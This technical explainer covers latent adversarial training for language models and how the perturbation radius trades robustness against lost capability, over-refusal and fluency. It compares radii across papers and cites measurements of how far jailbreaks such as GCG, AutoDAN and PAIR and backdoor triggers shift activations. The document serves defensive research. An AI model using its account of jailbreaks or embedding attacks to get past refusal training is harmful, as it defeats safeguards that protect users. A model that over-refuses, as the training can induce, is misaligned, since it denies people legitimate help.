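# The costs of a larger perturbation radius in latent adversarial training: lost capability, over-refusal and lost fluency

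## What latent adversarial training does and what the radius controls

Latent adversarial training (LAT) fine-tunes a neural network to keep behaving acceptably when something disturbs its internal computations. During training, a search procedure called the adversary looks for the most harmful change it can make to the network's activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. Training then adjusts the network until its output is acceptable despite that change. Researchers use LAT mostly on language models, either to make them keep refusing dangerous requests when users try to trick them, or to remove hidden triggers and hazardous knowledge.

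Whoever runs the training limits the size of the adversary's change. This limit is the perturbation radius, usually written ε (epsilon). A larger radius requires the model to behave well under larger changes, but the model may also lose some of its ability at ordinary tasks, refuse harmless requests, or write worse text.

### Activations, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute for a particular text are called activations, or latents. Unlike the model's weights, which are learned in training, activations change from one text to the next.

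Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Meta's Llama-2-7B, which much of the work on LAT uses, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every possible next token.

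Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and each update changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Developers teach models to refuse by fine-tuning them on dangerous requests paired with polite refusals. This training often fails to carry over to requests in an unfamiliar form, which is why people keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a harmful answer out of a model trained to refuse). Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities rather than removing them.

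The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which the model fails and then training on them. It can fix only the failures that the search finds.

### Where the idea came from

Some failures may be impossible to find by searching over inputs. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) takes an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factorised. The adversary would have to factorise it to trigger the misbehaviour in training, but after deployment the factors could appear in the model's input as soon as somebody published them.

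Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier by having it describe a kind of situation in which the model misbehaves, a "pseudo-input", instead of producing a complete input. He required that it still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the adversary can easily find one on which the model misbehaves, if one exists. Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable, and also failing to do anything interesting, so a model that refused every request would meet this standard.

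LAT is one way to do this, using altered activations as the pseudo-input. The adversary doesn't need the factors of RSA-2048 if it can push the network into the internal state that the factors would have caused. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), Casper, Schulze and colleagues credit Christiano's "Worst-case guarantees" (2019), Hubinger's essay and Adam Jermyn's "Latent adversarial training" (2022) for the thinking behind their experiments.

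Computer-vision researchers had already perturbed hidden layers for a different purpose. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did so in 2018 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Singh and colleagues (2019) and Park and Lee (2021) did so at smaller scales. Casper and colleagues describe this work as a defence against small changes to an image that needed little computation and limited the loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary adversarial training typically lowers that accuracy, so concern about lost accuracy predates the use of LAT on language models.

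### The objective

To write the method down, cut the network in two at some layer. The lower part, f, turns a text x into activations f(x). The upper part, g, turns activations into an output. The adversary adds a perturbation δ to the activations in between, so that the upper part receives f(x) + δ. With θ for the weights, y for the desired output and L for the loss, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ]

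In the inner maximisation, the adversary searches for the perturbation δᵢ to each training example i's activations that makes the loss as large as possible, with the norm ‖δᵢ‖ at most ε. The norm is usually the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, in which case the perturbed activations can lie anywhere in a ball of radius ε around the original ones. The outer minimisation adjusts the model's weights to keep this worst-case loss small.

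At ε = 0 the adversary can't perturb the activations, so the objective is that of ordinary fine-tuning. A larger ball of allowed perturbations contains every smaller one, so for any fixed weights the worst-case loss can't fall as ε grows. This assumes the adversary finds the worst point in the ball, but a real adversary searches by gradient steps and may miss it.

Casper and colleagues want latent adversarial training to produce a model that copes with inputs its developers didn't foresee, such as trojans (planted triggers that switch on a bad behaviour) and new jailbreaks. The perturbation stands in for whatever those inputs would do to the activations. The threat they consider is not an attacker who can edit the activations of a running model, and resistance to latent perturbations is not their final aim.

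The radius is hard to choose in large part because perturbed activations are an imperfect stand-in for perturbed inputs. Some patterns of activations don't correspond to any possible input. Casper and colleagues consider this an advantage because the adversary can reach failures for which nobody has an input. But the ball of radius ε may also contain states that no text would produce, and training the model to behave well in those states uses up some of its flexibility without making it safer. To reduce this risk, they also clip the perturbed activations to the range seen in the current batch of unperturbed ones, so ε is not the only limit on the adversary in their setup.

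### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The objective above describes an untargeted attack, in which the adversary raises the loss on the desired output without aiming for a particular bad output. Casper and colleagues use this version, which suits their purpose because it needs no examples of the failure. In their text generation experiments, they fine-tune on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing a single early layer, the fourth of 32.

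Sheshadri and colleagues use a targeted attack: they search for the perturbation that makes one specific bad output most likely, such as instructions in reply to a dangerous request. This requires data in triples of a harmful request x, a harmless completion c (normally a refusal) and a harmful completion r. They perturb the residual stream at several layers at once, each with its own radius, and chose four evenly spaced layers after some experimenting.

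The choice of attack affects where a large radius is likely to hurt. Untargeted attacks perturb the same examples on which the developer wants to preserve the model's performance, so the model has to do its ordinary work while perturbed. When Sheshadri and colleagues train for refusal, they perturb only the prompt tokens of harmful examples, not the completions. The adversary and the model train on different completions to the same prompt, so the prompt is the part they share. Benign conversations are not perturbed, so any harm to performance on them is indirect and comes from updates on harmful prompts, which change weights that benign prompts also use.

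### One training step

A single step of the targeted method, in the form used against jailbreaks, begins with a batch of harmful requests. The model processes each request up to the chosen layer, which gives the activations f(x). The adversary then looks for δ while the weights stay fixed, by minimising the attack loss

−log P(r | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(c | f(x) + δ))

where P is the probability that the upper part of the network gives to a completion. The first term is small when the harmful completion is likely. The other is small when the refusal is unlikely. Minimising the sum pushes the model toward the harmful answer and away from the refusal.

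The search uses projected gradient descent. At each step, the procedure computes how the attack loss changes with each entry of δ and moves δ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. If ‖δ‖ then exceeds ε, the procedure multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖, which brings δ back to the surface of the ball before the next step.

The radius enters the computation only here, as an upper limit on the norm of δ. If the search takes few or short steps, δ may never reach that limit. The same can happen if a small δ already makes the harmful answer nearly certain and the gradient becomes very small. The final norm of δ, called the reached norm, can thus be smaller than ε, in which case raising ε further changes nothing.

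Once the search ends, δ stays fixed and the weights move. The defence loss is the attack loss with the two completions swapped:

−log P(c | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(r | f(x) + δ))

The term in c is the toward term, which rewards the refusal. The term in r is the away term, which penalises the harmful completion. The away term is close to zero when the harmful completion is improbable (about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01) and rises steeply as its probability approaches one (about 2.3 at 0.9), so it acts mainly where the adversary has succeeded.

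Every example in the batch is a harmful request with a refusal as the right answer, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. To keep the model useful, the step adds a benign loss, which Sheshadri and colleagues compute on a separate set of harmless conversations, always without perturbation. This loss either trains the model on good answers to those conversations or keeps its predictions close to those of the original model. The step then updates the model to reduce the sum of the defence loss and the benign loss, and the next batch gets a new δ.

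A larger radius acts only on the defence loss in this sum. It makes that loss harder to reduce, so the harmful prompts tend to produce larger and longer-lasting updates. The benign loss keeps the same form, and it covers only the examples the developer put in the harmless set. If a large radius damages behaviour that those examples don't cover, the benign loss won't measure the damage.

### Perturbing the embeddings

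The cut between f and g can come directly after the embedding lookup. Casper and colleagues describe embeddings as the first latent state, which makes embedding-space adversarial training the first-layer case of LAT. Tokens are discrete, so an adversary can't make small changes to them along a gradient, and searching through strings of tokens is slow. Searching over embeddings allows such changes and takes far less compute, though the resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to real words.

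Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built two algorithms on this. Both place a separate ball of radius ε around each prompt token's embedding and set ε relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. Each step of the attack moves every coordinate by the same small amount α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the perturbation starts at zero, no coordinate can move more than Tα in T steps, however large ε is.

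The first algorithm, CAT, has the three parts described above: a toward loss, an away loss and a loss on benign data, which Xhonneux and colleagues call the utility loss. The away loss differs in that CAT minimises log P(r) itself. This has no lower limit, so training could reduce it indefinitely by making the harmful completion ever less likely. They therefore set a cutoff for the toward and away losses, beyond which only a thousandth of the slope remains. The safe answer in their training data is always "Sorry, I can't do that", which a model might come to overuse.

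CAPO, the other algorithm, uses no benign data. It compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original model that receives the clean prompt. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the safe answer relative to the copy, minus the corresponding amount for the harmful answer. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant chosen in advance. This pushes the preference for the safe answer toward a fixed size and penalizes overshooting as much as undershooting. Xhonneux and colleagues argue that this implicitly keeps the model close to the original and prevents it from collapsing into refusing everything. But the comparison uses only harmful prompts, so any protection for harmless prompts is indirect.

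Developers can combine the two approaches. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb both the embeddings and four later layers of the models they harden most thoroughly against jailbreaks. A single radius doesn't fully describe such a training run.

### Too small and too large

Christiano's two conditions on pseudo-inputs correspond to two ways a radius can be wrong. If ε is too small, the adversary can't find the failures because no permitted δ makes the harmful completion likely. The toward and away terms then start near zero, and the run is little more than ordinary refusal training. The resulting model may be safe throughout the ball but still fail on a jailbreak that moves its activations further than ε.

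If ε is too large, it becomes hard for the network to behave acceptably everywhere in the ball. A harmful prompt and a harmless one of the same length may have activations less than ε apart at the perturbed layer. The adversary can then add exactly the difference between them, so that the rest of the network receives identical activations in both cases. The defence loss favours beginning a refusal and the benign loss favours beginning an answer, and no setting of the weights above that layer can satisfy both. Training can move the two prompts apart in the layers below, if it can find weights that do so, or it can produce a network that is less robust or refuses the harmless request.

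Theory provides little guidance on which radius between these extremes works well, or whether any does for a given model. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and to choose in a principled way. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the size mattered, and they chose the bound in each experiment by trying several values.

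## Stating the radius in units that can be compared

A radius found by trial and error suits the training run it came from. Another developer can learn almost nothing from "ε = 6" alone, because a perturbation of length 6 could barely disturb one model and overwhelm another. To compare two runs, a reader needs to know which norm measures the perturbation, which layers receive it, and whether the limit applies to each token or to the whole prompt. The reader also needs the typical length of the unperturbed activations at those layers, and the number and size of the adversary's steps.

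### One token or the whole prompt

A prompt of T tokens has T activation vectors at each layer. If the bound applies to each token, the adversary can add a vector of length ε at every position, and the combined perturbation has length √(Tε²) = ε√T. For ε = 6 and a prompt of 100 tokens, the combined length is 60. If the bound applies to the whole prompt, the combined length can be at most 6, so the adversary can move every token's activation by 0.6, or move one by 6 and leave the others unchanged.

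Two papers could therefore both report ε = 6 while allowing perturbations that differ tenfold in size, and this factor grows with prompt length. A whole-prompt bound also allows the adversary less perturbation per token on longer prompts, so the mix of prompt lengths in the training data affects how hard the training is.

Xhonneux and colleagues bound the perturbation to each token separately. Sheshadri and colleagues and Casper and colleagues write the constraint as ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε, where i indexes the training examples. Taken literally, this bounds the whole perturbation to an example, across all its tokens. Code can easily differ from this formula, because programs usually store activations as an array with one row per token, and computing the norm row by row gives a per-token bound.

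### Norms and dimensions

Casper and colleagues state their method for any Lp norm, including the Euclidean norm and the maximum norm (the size of the largest entry). A maximum-norm bound of ε lets each of the d entries reach ε, so the Euclidean length can be up to ε√d, or 64ε at a width of 4,096. Readers therefore need to convert a maximum-norm radius before comparing it with a Euclidean one.

The effect of a perturbation of a given length also depends on the width d. Suppose that pushing the activations along one direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. An adversary that finds this direction can apply a perturbation of the full length ε along it. A random vector of length ε is spread over all d dimensions, so its typical component along that direction is only ε/√d. For ε = 6 and a width of 4,096, that is 6/64, or about 0.09.

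Casper and colleagues compare LAT with training under random latent perturbations of the same norm, and LAT usually gives the better trade-off between performance on clean data and robustness. Using equal norms is a fair way to test whether searching for a bad direction helps. But in a model of that width, a random perturbation typically pushes only a sixty-fourth as far along any given direction as one aimed in that direction, so a model that tolerates random noise of length ε may have little protection against a chosen perturbation of the same length.

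### The length of the activations

How much a perturbation changes a vector depends on their relative lengths. In models such as Llama, each layer rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size before using it, so the layer responds mainly to the vector's direction. A perturbation of length ε can rotate a vector of length a by at most arcsin(ε/a), provided ε is smaller than a. With ε = 6, this limit is about 37 degrees for a vector of length 10 and about 3 degrees for a vector of length 100.

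The ratio of ε to the median activation length at the perturbed layer is more informative than ε alone. The median is safer than the mean because, in many language models, the first token's residual vector is far longer than the others. Developers should measure the ratio again after training, since training can lengthen the activations and so make a fixed ε relatively smaller.

The norm of the residual stream usually grows with depth because every layer adds to it, so the same ε is a smaller perturbation, relative to that norm, at a later layer. For embeddings, the size of a perturbation can also depend on whether it is added before or after they are scaled. Google's Gemma models multiply each embedding by √d before the first layer, a factor of 48 in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. A perturbation of length 6 added before the multiplication has length 288 after it.

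To remove hazardous knowledge, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which trains a model to replace its activations on hazardous texts with a fixed random vector at some layer ℓ. They got the greatest benefit from attacking layer ℓ−1. When they attacked layer ℓ−2, they needed a smaller ε than usual, because otherwise the adversary prevented the model from unlearning at all. A radius that works at one layer may therefore be too large at an adjacent layer.

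Perturbing several layers makes radii even harder to compare. The residual stream carries an early perturbation forward, and the adversary adds later ones to it. If the layers in between passed the perturbations on unchanged, four of length ε would add up to 4ε if they all pointed the same way and to 2ε if they were at right angles to each other. Real layers can amplify or shrink perturbations, so the total can even exceed 4ε. A run with ε = 6 at four layers may therefore disturb the last layers far more than a run with ε = 6 at one layer.

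### The radius allowed and the norm reached

Everything so far concerns what the adversary is allowed to do. The reached norm also depends on its steps. In the sign-based search that Xhonneux and colleagues use, k steps of size α move each coordinate by at most kα, so a token moves by at most

kα√d

It moves this far only if no coordinate ever reverses direction.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) train LAT models to compare with the different jailbreak defence they propose in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*. Their adversary perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, with a Euclidean bound of 6.0, 16 steps of projected gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.001. They use the same settings for four models.

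With sign-like steps and a width of 4,096, a token can move at most 16 × 0.001 × 64, or about 1.02, at any one layer. If the bound of 6.0 applies to each token, the adversary never reaches it, and the run would have gone the same way with a bound of 2 or 60. Any loss of utility in the trained models would then come from perturbations at most about a sixth as long as the stated radius.

If the bound of 6 applies to the whole prompt, it takes effect only above about 34 tokens, because without it the combined perturbation over T tokens could reach 1.02√T. On a 100-token prompt, the bound limits the root-mean-square perturbation per token to 0.6. Under either reading, then, no token moves by more than about 1 at any one layer.

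The conclusion depends on the update rule, and Assogba and colleagues don't specify the rule or whether the bound is per token. They cite both Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues for the method, which doesn't settle it. If they used Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each coordinate's step to the recent size of its gradient, the figure of 1.02 would be roughly right, because Adam also tends to move each coordinate by about the learning rate. A plain gradient step moves by the learning rate times the length of the gradient, so the gradients would need to average at least 375 in length for the adversary to cover a distance of 6 in 16 steps. If the search first scaled the gradient to length one, the total movement could not exceed 0.016. The published settings could therefore produce perturbations that fill the ball or are too small to matter.

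A developer can avoid this uncertainty by recording the norm of δ for each token at the end of every search and the share of perturbations that reached the bound. If that share is close to zero, the adversary needs more or longer steps rather than a larger ε. Dividing the recorded norms by the median activation norm at the same layer gives figures that other developers can compare with their own.

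### Published radii

The table lists the radii that two papers report for particular models. The last column is kα√d, where d is the model's width. This formula assumes sign-like steps starting from zero, which is only a guess for the runs of Assogba and colleagues.

| Run | Model | Width | ε | Steps × step size | Furthest a token can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assogba and colleagues, LAT | Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 6.0 | 16 × 0.001 | 0.77 |
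| same | Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 6.0 | 16 × 0.001 | 0.96 |
| same | Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 6.0 | 16 × 0.001 | 0.96 |
| same | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 6.0 | 16 × 0.001 | 1.02 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAT | Gemma-2B | 2,048 | 0.3 (main text: 0.1) | 10 × 0.001 | 0.45 |
| same | Phi-3-mini | 3,072 | 0.3 (main text: 0.1) | 10 × 0.001 | 0.55 |
| same | Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 0.05 | 10 × 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| same | Zephyr-7B | 4,096 | 0.075 | 10 × 0.0001 | 0.064 |
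| same | Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 0.05 | 10 × 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| Xhonneux and colleagues, CAPO | Gemma-2B | 2,048 | 0.1 | 10 × 0.001 | 0.45 |
| same | Phi-3-mini | 3,072 | 0.05 (main text: 0.1) | 10 × 0.001 | 0.55 |

Sheshadri and colleagues leave ε open in the definition of their attack against jailbreaks, and Casper and colleagues ran every experiment at several values.

The largest radius in the table is 120 times the smallest, but that ratio doesn't measure how much stronger the adversary was, because the papers define the radius differently. Assogba and colleagues, who used the largest, state their bound in the model's own units and perturb three later layers as well as the embeddings. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb only the embeddings and set ε relative to the average size of the model's embeddings. Even within the first group of rows, the same ε describes different conditions in different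 models, because layer 24 is close to the end of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, but little more than halfway through the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B.

The bracketed values reflect an inconsistency in the paper by Xhonneux and colleagues. The main text gives ε = 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini without separating the two algorithms. The hyperparameter tables in the appendix give 0.3 for both models under CAT, but 0.1 for Gemma and 0.05 for Phi-3-mini under CAPO, so the main text matches them only for Gemma with CAPO. The appendix also gives two values of the constant β for Phi-3-mini with CAPO, 0.5 in the prose and 0.25 in the table. The tables are probably the better guide, since they list each run separately. If they are right, a claim that CAT keeps Gemma useful "at ε = 0.1" understates the radius by a factor of three. Anyone who wants to reproduce the results should check the released training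 code.

It's also unclear whether the step size, like the radius, is relative to the length of the embeddings. If m is the average length of a model's embeddings and the radius ε is a fraction of it, the adversary may move each token by up to εm. The paper gives the step size as a plain number. If that number is in the raw units of the embeddings, the adversary for Zephyr-7B can move a token by at most 0.064, while the bound is 0.075m, so the bound has an effect only if m is below about 0.85. For Phi-3-mini with CAPO, the threshold is about 11, so the radius is much more likely to matter. If the steps also scale with m, the Zephyr adversary can move a token by at most 0.064m and never reaches its bound.

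Xhonneux and colleagues also tried a version of CAPO on Gemma with a single attack step of size ε. A sign step of that size has length ε√d, which is far outside the ball, so projection brings it back to the surface and the perturbation's norm is ε wherever the gradient isn't zero. This version improved robustness about as much as the ten-step version did, with slightly worse utility. The ten-step adversary may have stopped short of the bound on some prompts, which would help explain the difference in utility, but the two versions also search differently.

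### Attempts at a better metric

Dividing ε by the typical activation length corrects for overall size but still treats every direction alike. Casper and colleagues point out that this is reasonable for pixels, whose values have similar distributions, but not for hidden activations, where each neuron can have its own range. A change of 1 might be normal for one neuron but very large for another. They therefore tried a normalised distance as well as the standard one, found no clear difference, and pooled the two sets of runs in their main figures.

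They ran LAT at several values of ε and compared the resulting models' clean and robust performance, so their finding is about which trade-offs between the two they could reach. Two metrics can lead to equally good models even if they give very different sizes for the same perturbation. Their clipping may also have hidden a difference between the metrics, because it rules out some of the most extreme perturbations under either one. The result suggests that normalising won't by itself reduce LAT's side effects, but a normalised radius might still be easier to compare between models.

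Sheshadri and colleagues tried a more thorough correction called whitening. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which activations vary most, then divides the coordinate along each direction by its standard deviation, so that every direction has a standard deviation of one. The adversary searches for a perturbation η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε in these new coordinates, and the procedure then converts η back and adds it to the residual stream. The ball ‖η‖ ≤ ε becomes an ellipsoid in the original coordinates, and the adversary can move by up to sε along a direction in which activations have standard deviation s.

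A whitened radius is a number of standard deviations, which makes it easier to interpret than a length in the model's own units, though its scale is still unfamiliar. In d whitened dimensions, an ordinary activation lies about √d from the average, because it deviates by about one standard deviation in each dimension. With all 4,096 dimensions in use, that distance is about 64, so a radius of 6 is less than a tenth of it. But a move of 6 along a single direction is six standard deviations, far more than ordinary text produces if the activations are even roughly normally distributed.

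Sheshadri and colleagues tested whitening on a task in which Llama-2-7B had to forget the Harry Potter books. They report that the model forgot less than with the ordinary norm but also lost less general ability. The effect of whitening is hard to isolate because they also switched to low-rank adapters, small added matrices that they trained in place of the full weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the models trained with LAT scored 0.439 in the ordinary setup and 0.440 in the whitened one, while the models trained without LAT fell from 0.456 to 0.432. The models without LAT had no perturbation to whiten, so the adapters probably caused their drop. LAT seems to reduce general ability less in the whitened setup largely because the models without LAT scored lower there.

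The forgetting scores have a similar problem. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much the models revealed about the books when the prompt included a summary of the series. LAT lowered this score from 0.116 to 0.039 in the ordinary setup, but only from 0.130 to 0.119 in the whitened setup. Whitening may have pointed the adversary in less useful directions, or the whitened radius may have allowed a weaker perturbation. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to hold the adapters fixed and match the two adversaries on a common measure, such as the norm each perturbation reaches in the original coordinates or the loss it causes before training begins.

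## Deciding how large the radius must be to matter for safety

Dividing a radius by the typical activation length lets a developer compare two runs, but it doesn't show whether either radius is large enough to prevent real failures. To judge that, the developer could compare the radius with how far real attacks move activations, or with the distance between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. A stricter standard would require the radius to cover every activation state that a real input could produce. The developer could also ignore distances and raise the radius until attacks left out of training stop working.

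### How far attacks move activations

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, come closest to measuring the displacement that a jailbreak causes. They took 100 harmful requests and ran three attacks on four models. GCG appends a string of tokens optimised with the model's gradients, AutoDAN rewrites the prompt with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses a second language model to rephrase the request until the target model complies. Lin and colleagues recorded the final hidden state at the last prompt token, then measured its position along the line from the average harmful prompt to the average harmless one.

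The table shows the length of that line (the gap) and how far each attack moved the average request toward the harmless end, with failed attempts in brackets. All values are sums or differences of the distances that Lin and colleagues report.

| Model | Gap | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 90.5 | 39.5 (12.4) | 38.9 (10.1) | 56.1 (47.5) |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.5 | 31.2 (9.8) | 29.9 (20.2) | 34.6 (32.4) |
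| Llama-3-8B | 75.3 | 15.0 (12.7) | 19.3 (9.7) | 27.2 (25.1) |
| Gemma-7B | 79.4 | 33.2 (30.8) | 28.0 (10.5) | 35.6 (37.6) |

Successful attacks covered between 43% and 62% of the gap on Llama-2-7B, but only 20% to 36% on Llama-3-8B. GCG and AutoDAN stopped as soon as they succeeded, so their figures are probably close to the least movement they needed. But no single distance separates success from failure, because on Llama-2-7B the failed PAIR prompts moved further than the successful GCG prompts.

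The distances of 39 to 56 for Llama-2-7B can't be taken as the radius it needs, because they were measured at the end of the network, while LAT perturbs earlier layers. Activations in those layers have different lengths, and a small change there can grow through the remaining layers. The measurements also leave out any movement perpendicular to the line, so the full displacement is probably longer. Finally, a jailbreak that adds tokens creates positions that don't exist in the original prompt, so no displacement can be measured at those positions.

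The full displacement could also overstate the radius needed. A jailbreak that wraps a request in a long story changes the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. Suppose it moves them by 40 in total, but only by 5 along the directions that determine whether the model refuses. An adversary with a radius of 6 can reproduce that shift of 5, and training against that adversary may be enough to stop the jailbreak.

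Random perturbations offer another way to estimate how large the radius must be. In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) shifted the activations of harmful prompts in random directions inside Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model. Without a shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the prompts. At the first layer, the share it resisted fell sharply once the shift reached a length of 10 to 20. Later layers required longer shifts to produce this drop. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a safety boundary that expands with depth, though it may partly reflect growth in the norm of the residual stream.

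An adversary that chooses its direction should need a shift much shorter than 10 to 20, because a random shift of length 15 in Vicuna-7B's 4,096-dimensional activations typically moves them only about 0.23 along any one direction. Gao and colleagues' figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on the distance at which failures begin. Real jailbreaks aren't random either, and a random shift long enough to stop refusals may also garble the model's answers.

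Backdoors may be easier to measure, because the same trigger can be added to many prompts. *BEEAR* (2024) compares activations with and without triggers at layer 9 of several backdoored models. Within each model, the trigger shifted different prompts in roughly the same direction, which suggests that one fixed perturbation can approximate its effect. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) measures how strongly a trigger shifts the average activation at each layer of a Gemma model. But both comparisons require a known trigger, and developers usually use LAT because they don't have one. They could plant their own trigger in a copy of the model and measure the shift it causes, but an unknown trigger might cause a larger shift.

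A developer choosing ε needs to know the full Euclidean length of the displacement at the perturbed layer, for each token, relative to the usual activation length there. No published study appears to report this. A developer could measure it with little compute by running each harmful request with and without a successful jailbreak and comparing the activations at the last token of the two prompts. Harmless rewordings of the same requests would serve as a control, since any change of wording moves activations to some extent.

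### The gap between harmful and harmless prompts

The gap in the table above is easier to measure because it requires no attacks, but setting ε equal to it would probably make the radius larger than necessary. The successful attacks that Lin and colleagues studied stopped well short of the average harmless prompt, which suggests that a jailbreak does not have to make a harmful prompt look like a harmless one.

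Jailbroken prompts may not lie between the two groups. Gao and colleagues analysed 32,507 prompts in Vicuna-7B and found that jailbreaks mostly formed regions of their own. At every layer, fewer than 40% of them fell inside the region that ordinary harmful prompts occupy. They also found that a straight line separated harmful from benign activations with 100 prompts of each type, but not with 5,000. Lin and colleagues used 100 of each, on different models and at a different layer, so their clearer pattern may be partly due to the sample size.

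The radius needed also depends on the layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) plots 150 prompts of each type in Llama-2-7B. Successful jailbreaks lie between the harmful and harmless groups at layer 5, then move toward the harmful group by layers 10 and 15. If that's right, a jailbreak can succeed even though the model's middle layers represent the prompt much like one it would refuse. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) measures the angle between the activations of jailbroken prompts and a "harmfulness" direction, but an angle can't be converted into a radius without the vectors' lengths.

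The gap is more useful as a rough sign that ε may be large enough for the adversary to turn a harmful prompt's activations into a harmless one's. It is only rough because the groups overlap and some pairs are much closer together than the averages suggest.

### Covering every state an input could produce

A very cautious developer might want the ball to include every state that a dangerous input could cause, but this is difficult because the states a model can reach don't form a ball. Christiano's original proposal had the same aim, since the adversary was supposed to find any failure that existed.

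Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, and each produces one set of activations. The perturbation ball contains infinitely many points, so almost none of them correspond exactly to a prompt. Large parts of the ball may also be far from any activations that text can produce. This distance matters more than the lack of an exact match, because the model probably behaves similarly at points that are close together.

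Suppose, for example, that the activations text can produce vary mainly along 100 of the 4,096 dimensions. A random perturbation would then have about 98% of its squared length in the other 3,996. The adversary follows gradients instead of moving at random, but the norm constraint doesn't keep it within those 100 dimensions. Clipping each neuron to its usual range, as Casper and colleagues do, still allows combinations of values that no prompt would produce.

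Dangerous inputs can also fall outside the ball. Covering them all would require a radius that reaches the most distant one, and nobody can find that input without searching all possible prompts, which is the task LAT was meant to avoid. A ball that large would extend equally far in every other direction, including toward harmless prompts, so covering every dangerous input would almost certainly conflict with keeping the model useful.

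Coverage may be too strict a requirement. Fine-tuning against a perturbation changes weights that the model also uses in many other states, so better behaviour inside the ball can carry over to inputs outside it. Experiments are needed to measure how far it carries over.

### Why training gives no certificate

Even within the ball, a successful training run doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. For a given model and prompt, let M(ε) be the largest loss at any point in the ball. The adversary's search ends at one perturbation δ, where the loss is L(δ), and

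L(δ) ≤ M(ε)

Training makes L(δ), the loss at the perturbation the attack finds, small. This means only that the search failed to find a bad point in the ball of radius ε. A certificate would require proof that M(ε), the maximum loss in that ball, is small, and gradient attacks can't provide it because they give only a lower bound on M(ε). A longer search, or one that starts from several random points, can raise the lower bound but can't give an upper bound. Each ball also surrounds the activations of only one prompt, so a certificate for every training prompt would still not cover new prompts.

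Training can also weaken the adversary's search. If the loss becomes nearly flat around a prompt, the gradient no longer guides the search toward a perturbation that causes bad behavior, even when one exists within the radius. The model then looks robust because the attack has stopped working, a problem known as gradient masking or obfuscation.

Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation to test whether an attack could still use the trained models' gradients. This unconstrained embedding attack broke every model they had trained. The loss on the harmful target fell to zero, well below the level at which the models gave an affirmative response to all the harmful requests. The gradients were therefore still usable, which gives some reassurance that the attack was sound. When the perturbation's radius was limited, the trained models resisted better than the original ones.

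The same test shows that the enforced margin, the distance activations can be pushed before the model misbehaves, is finite in all these models. This is expected, because an adversary without a limit can replace a harmful prompt's embeddings with those of any other prompt, including one where an affirmative reply is appropriate. A developer therefore shouldn't keep raising ε until unconstrained attacks fail.

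Finding the distance at which each model first fails is more informative. A developer can do this by attacking the finished model with a gradually increasing limit on perturbation size and recording the smallest perturbation that produces a harmful answer. This distance can be larger or smaller than the training radius. It overestimates the true margin whenever a better search would have found a smaller perturbation that causes failure.

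### Testing with attacks left out of training

Distances and training losses aren't enough to determine how large the radius must be, so the most defensible measure is the success rate of attacks not used in training. The developer sets a target in advance, such as a success rate below 5% for every type of attack, then trains at several radii and picks the smallest that meets it. That radius can be well below the displacement that jailbreaks cause, provided that the training generalizes to larger displacements.

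The attacks used to test a radius need to be of different kinds. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with CAT, GCG's success rate fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's fell only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, CAT cut GCG's success rate from 25% to 5% and left PAIR's at 40%. A developer who had tested only GCG might have thought these radii were nearly large enough. The results don't show whether a larger radius would have stopped PAIR, because PAIR's rewritten prompts may exploit a weakness that perturbing the embeddings doesn't reproduce.

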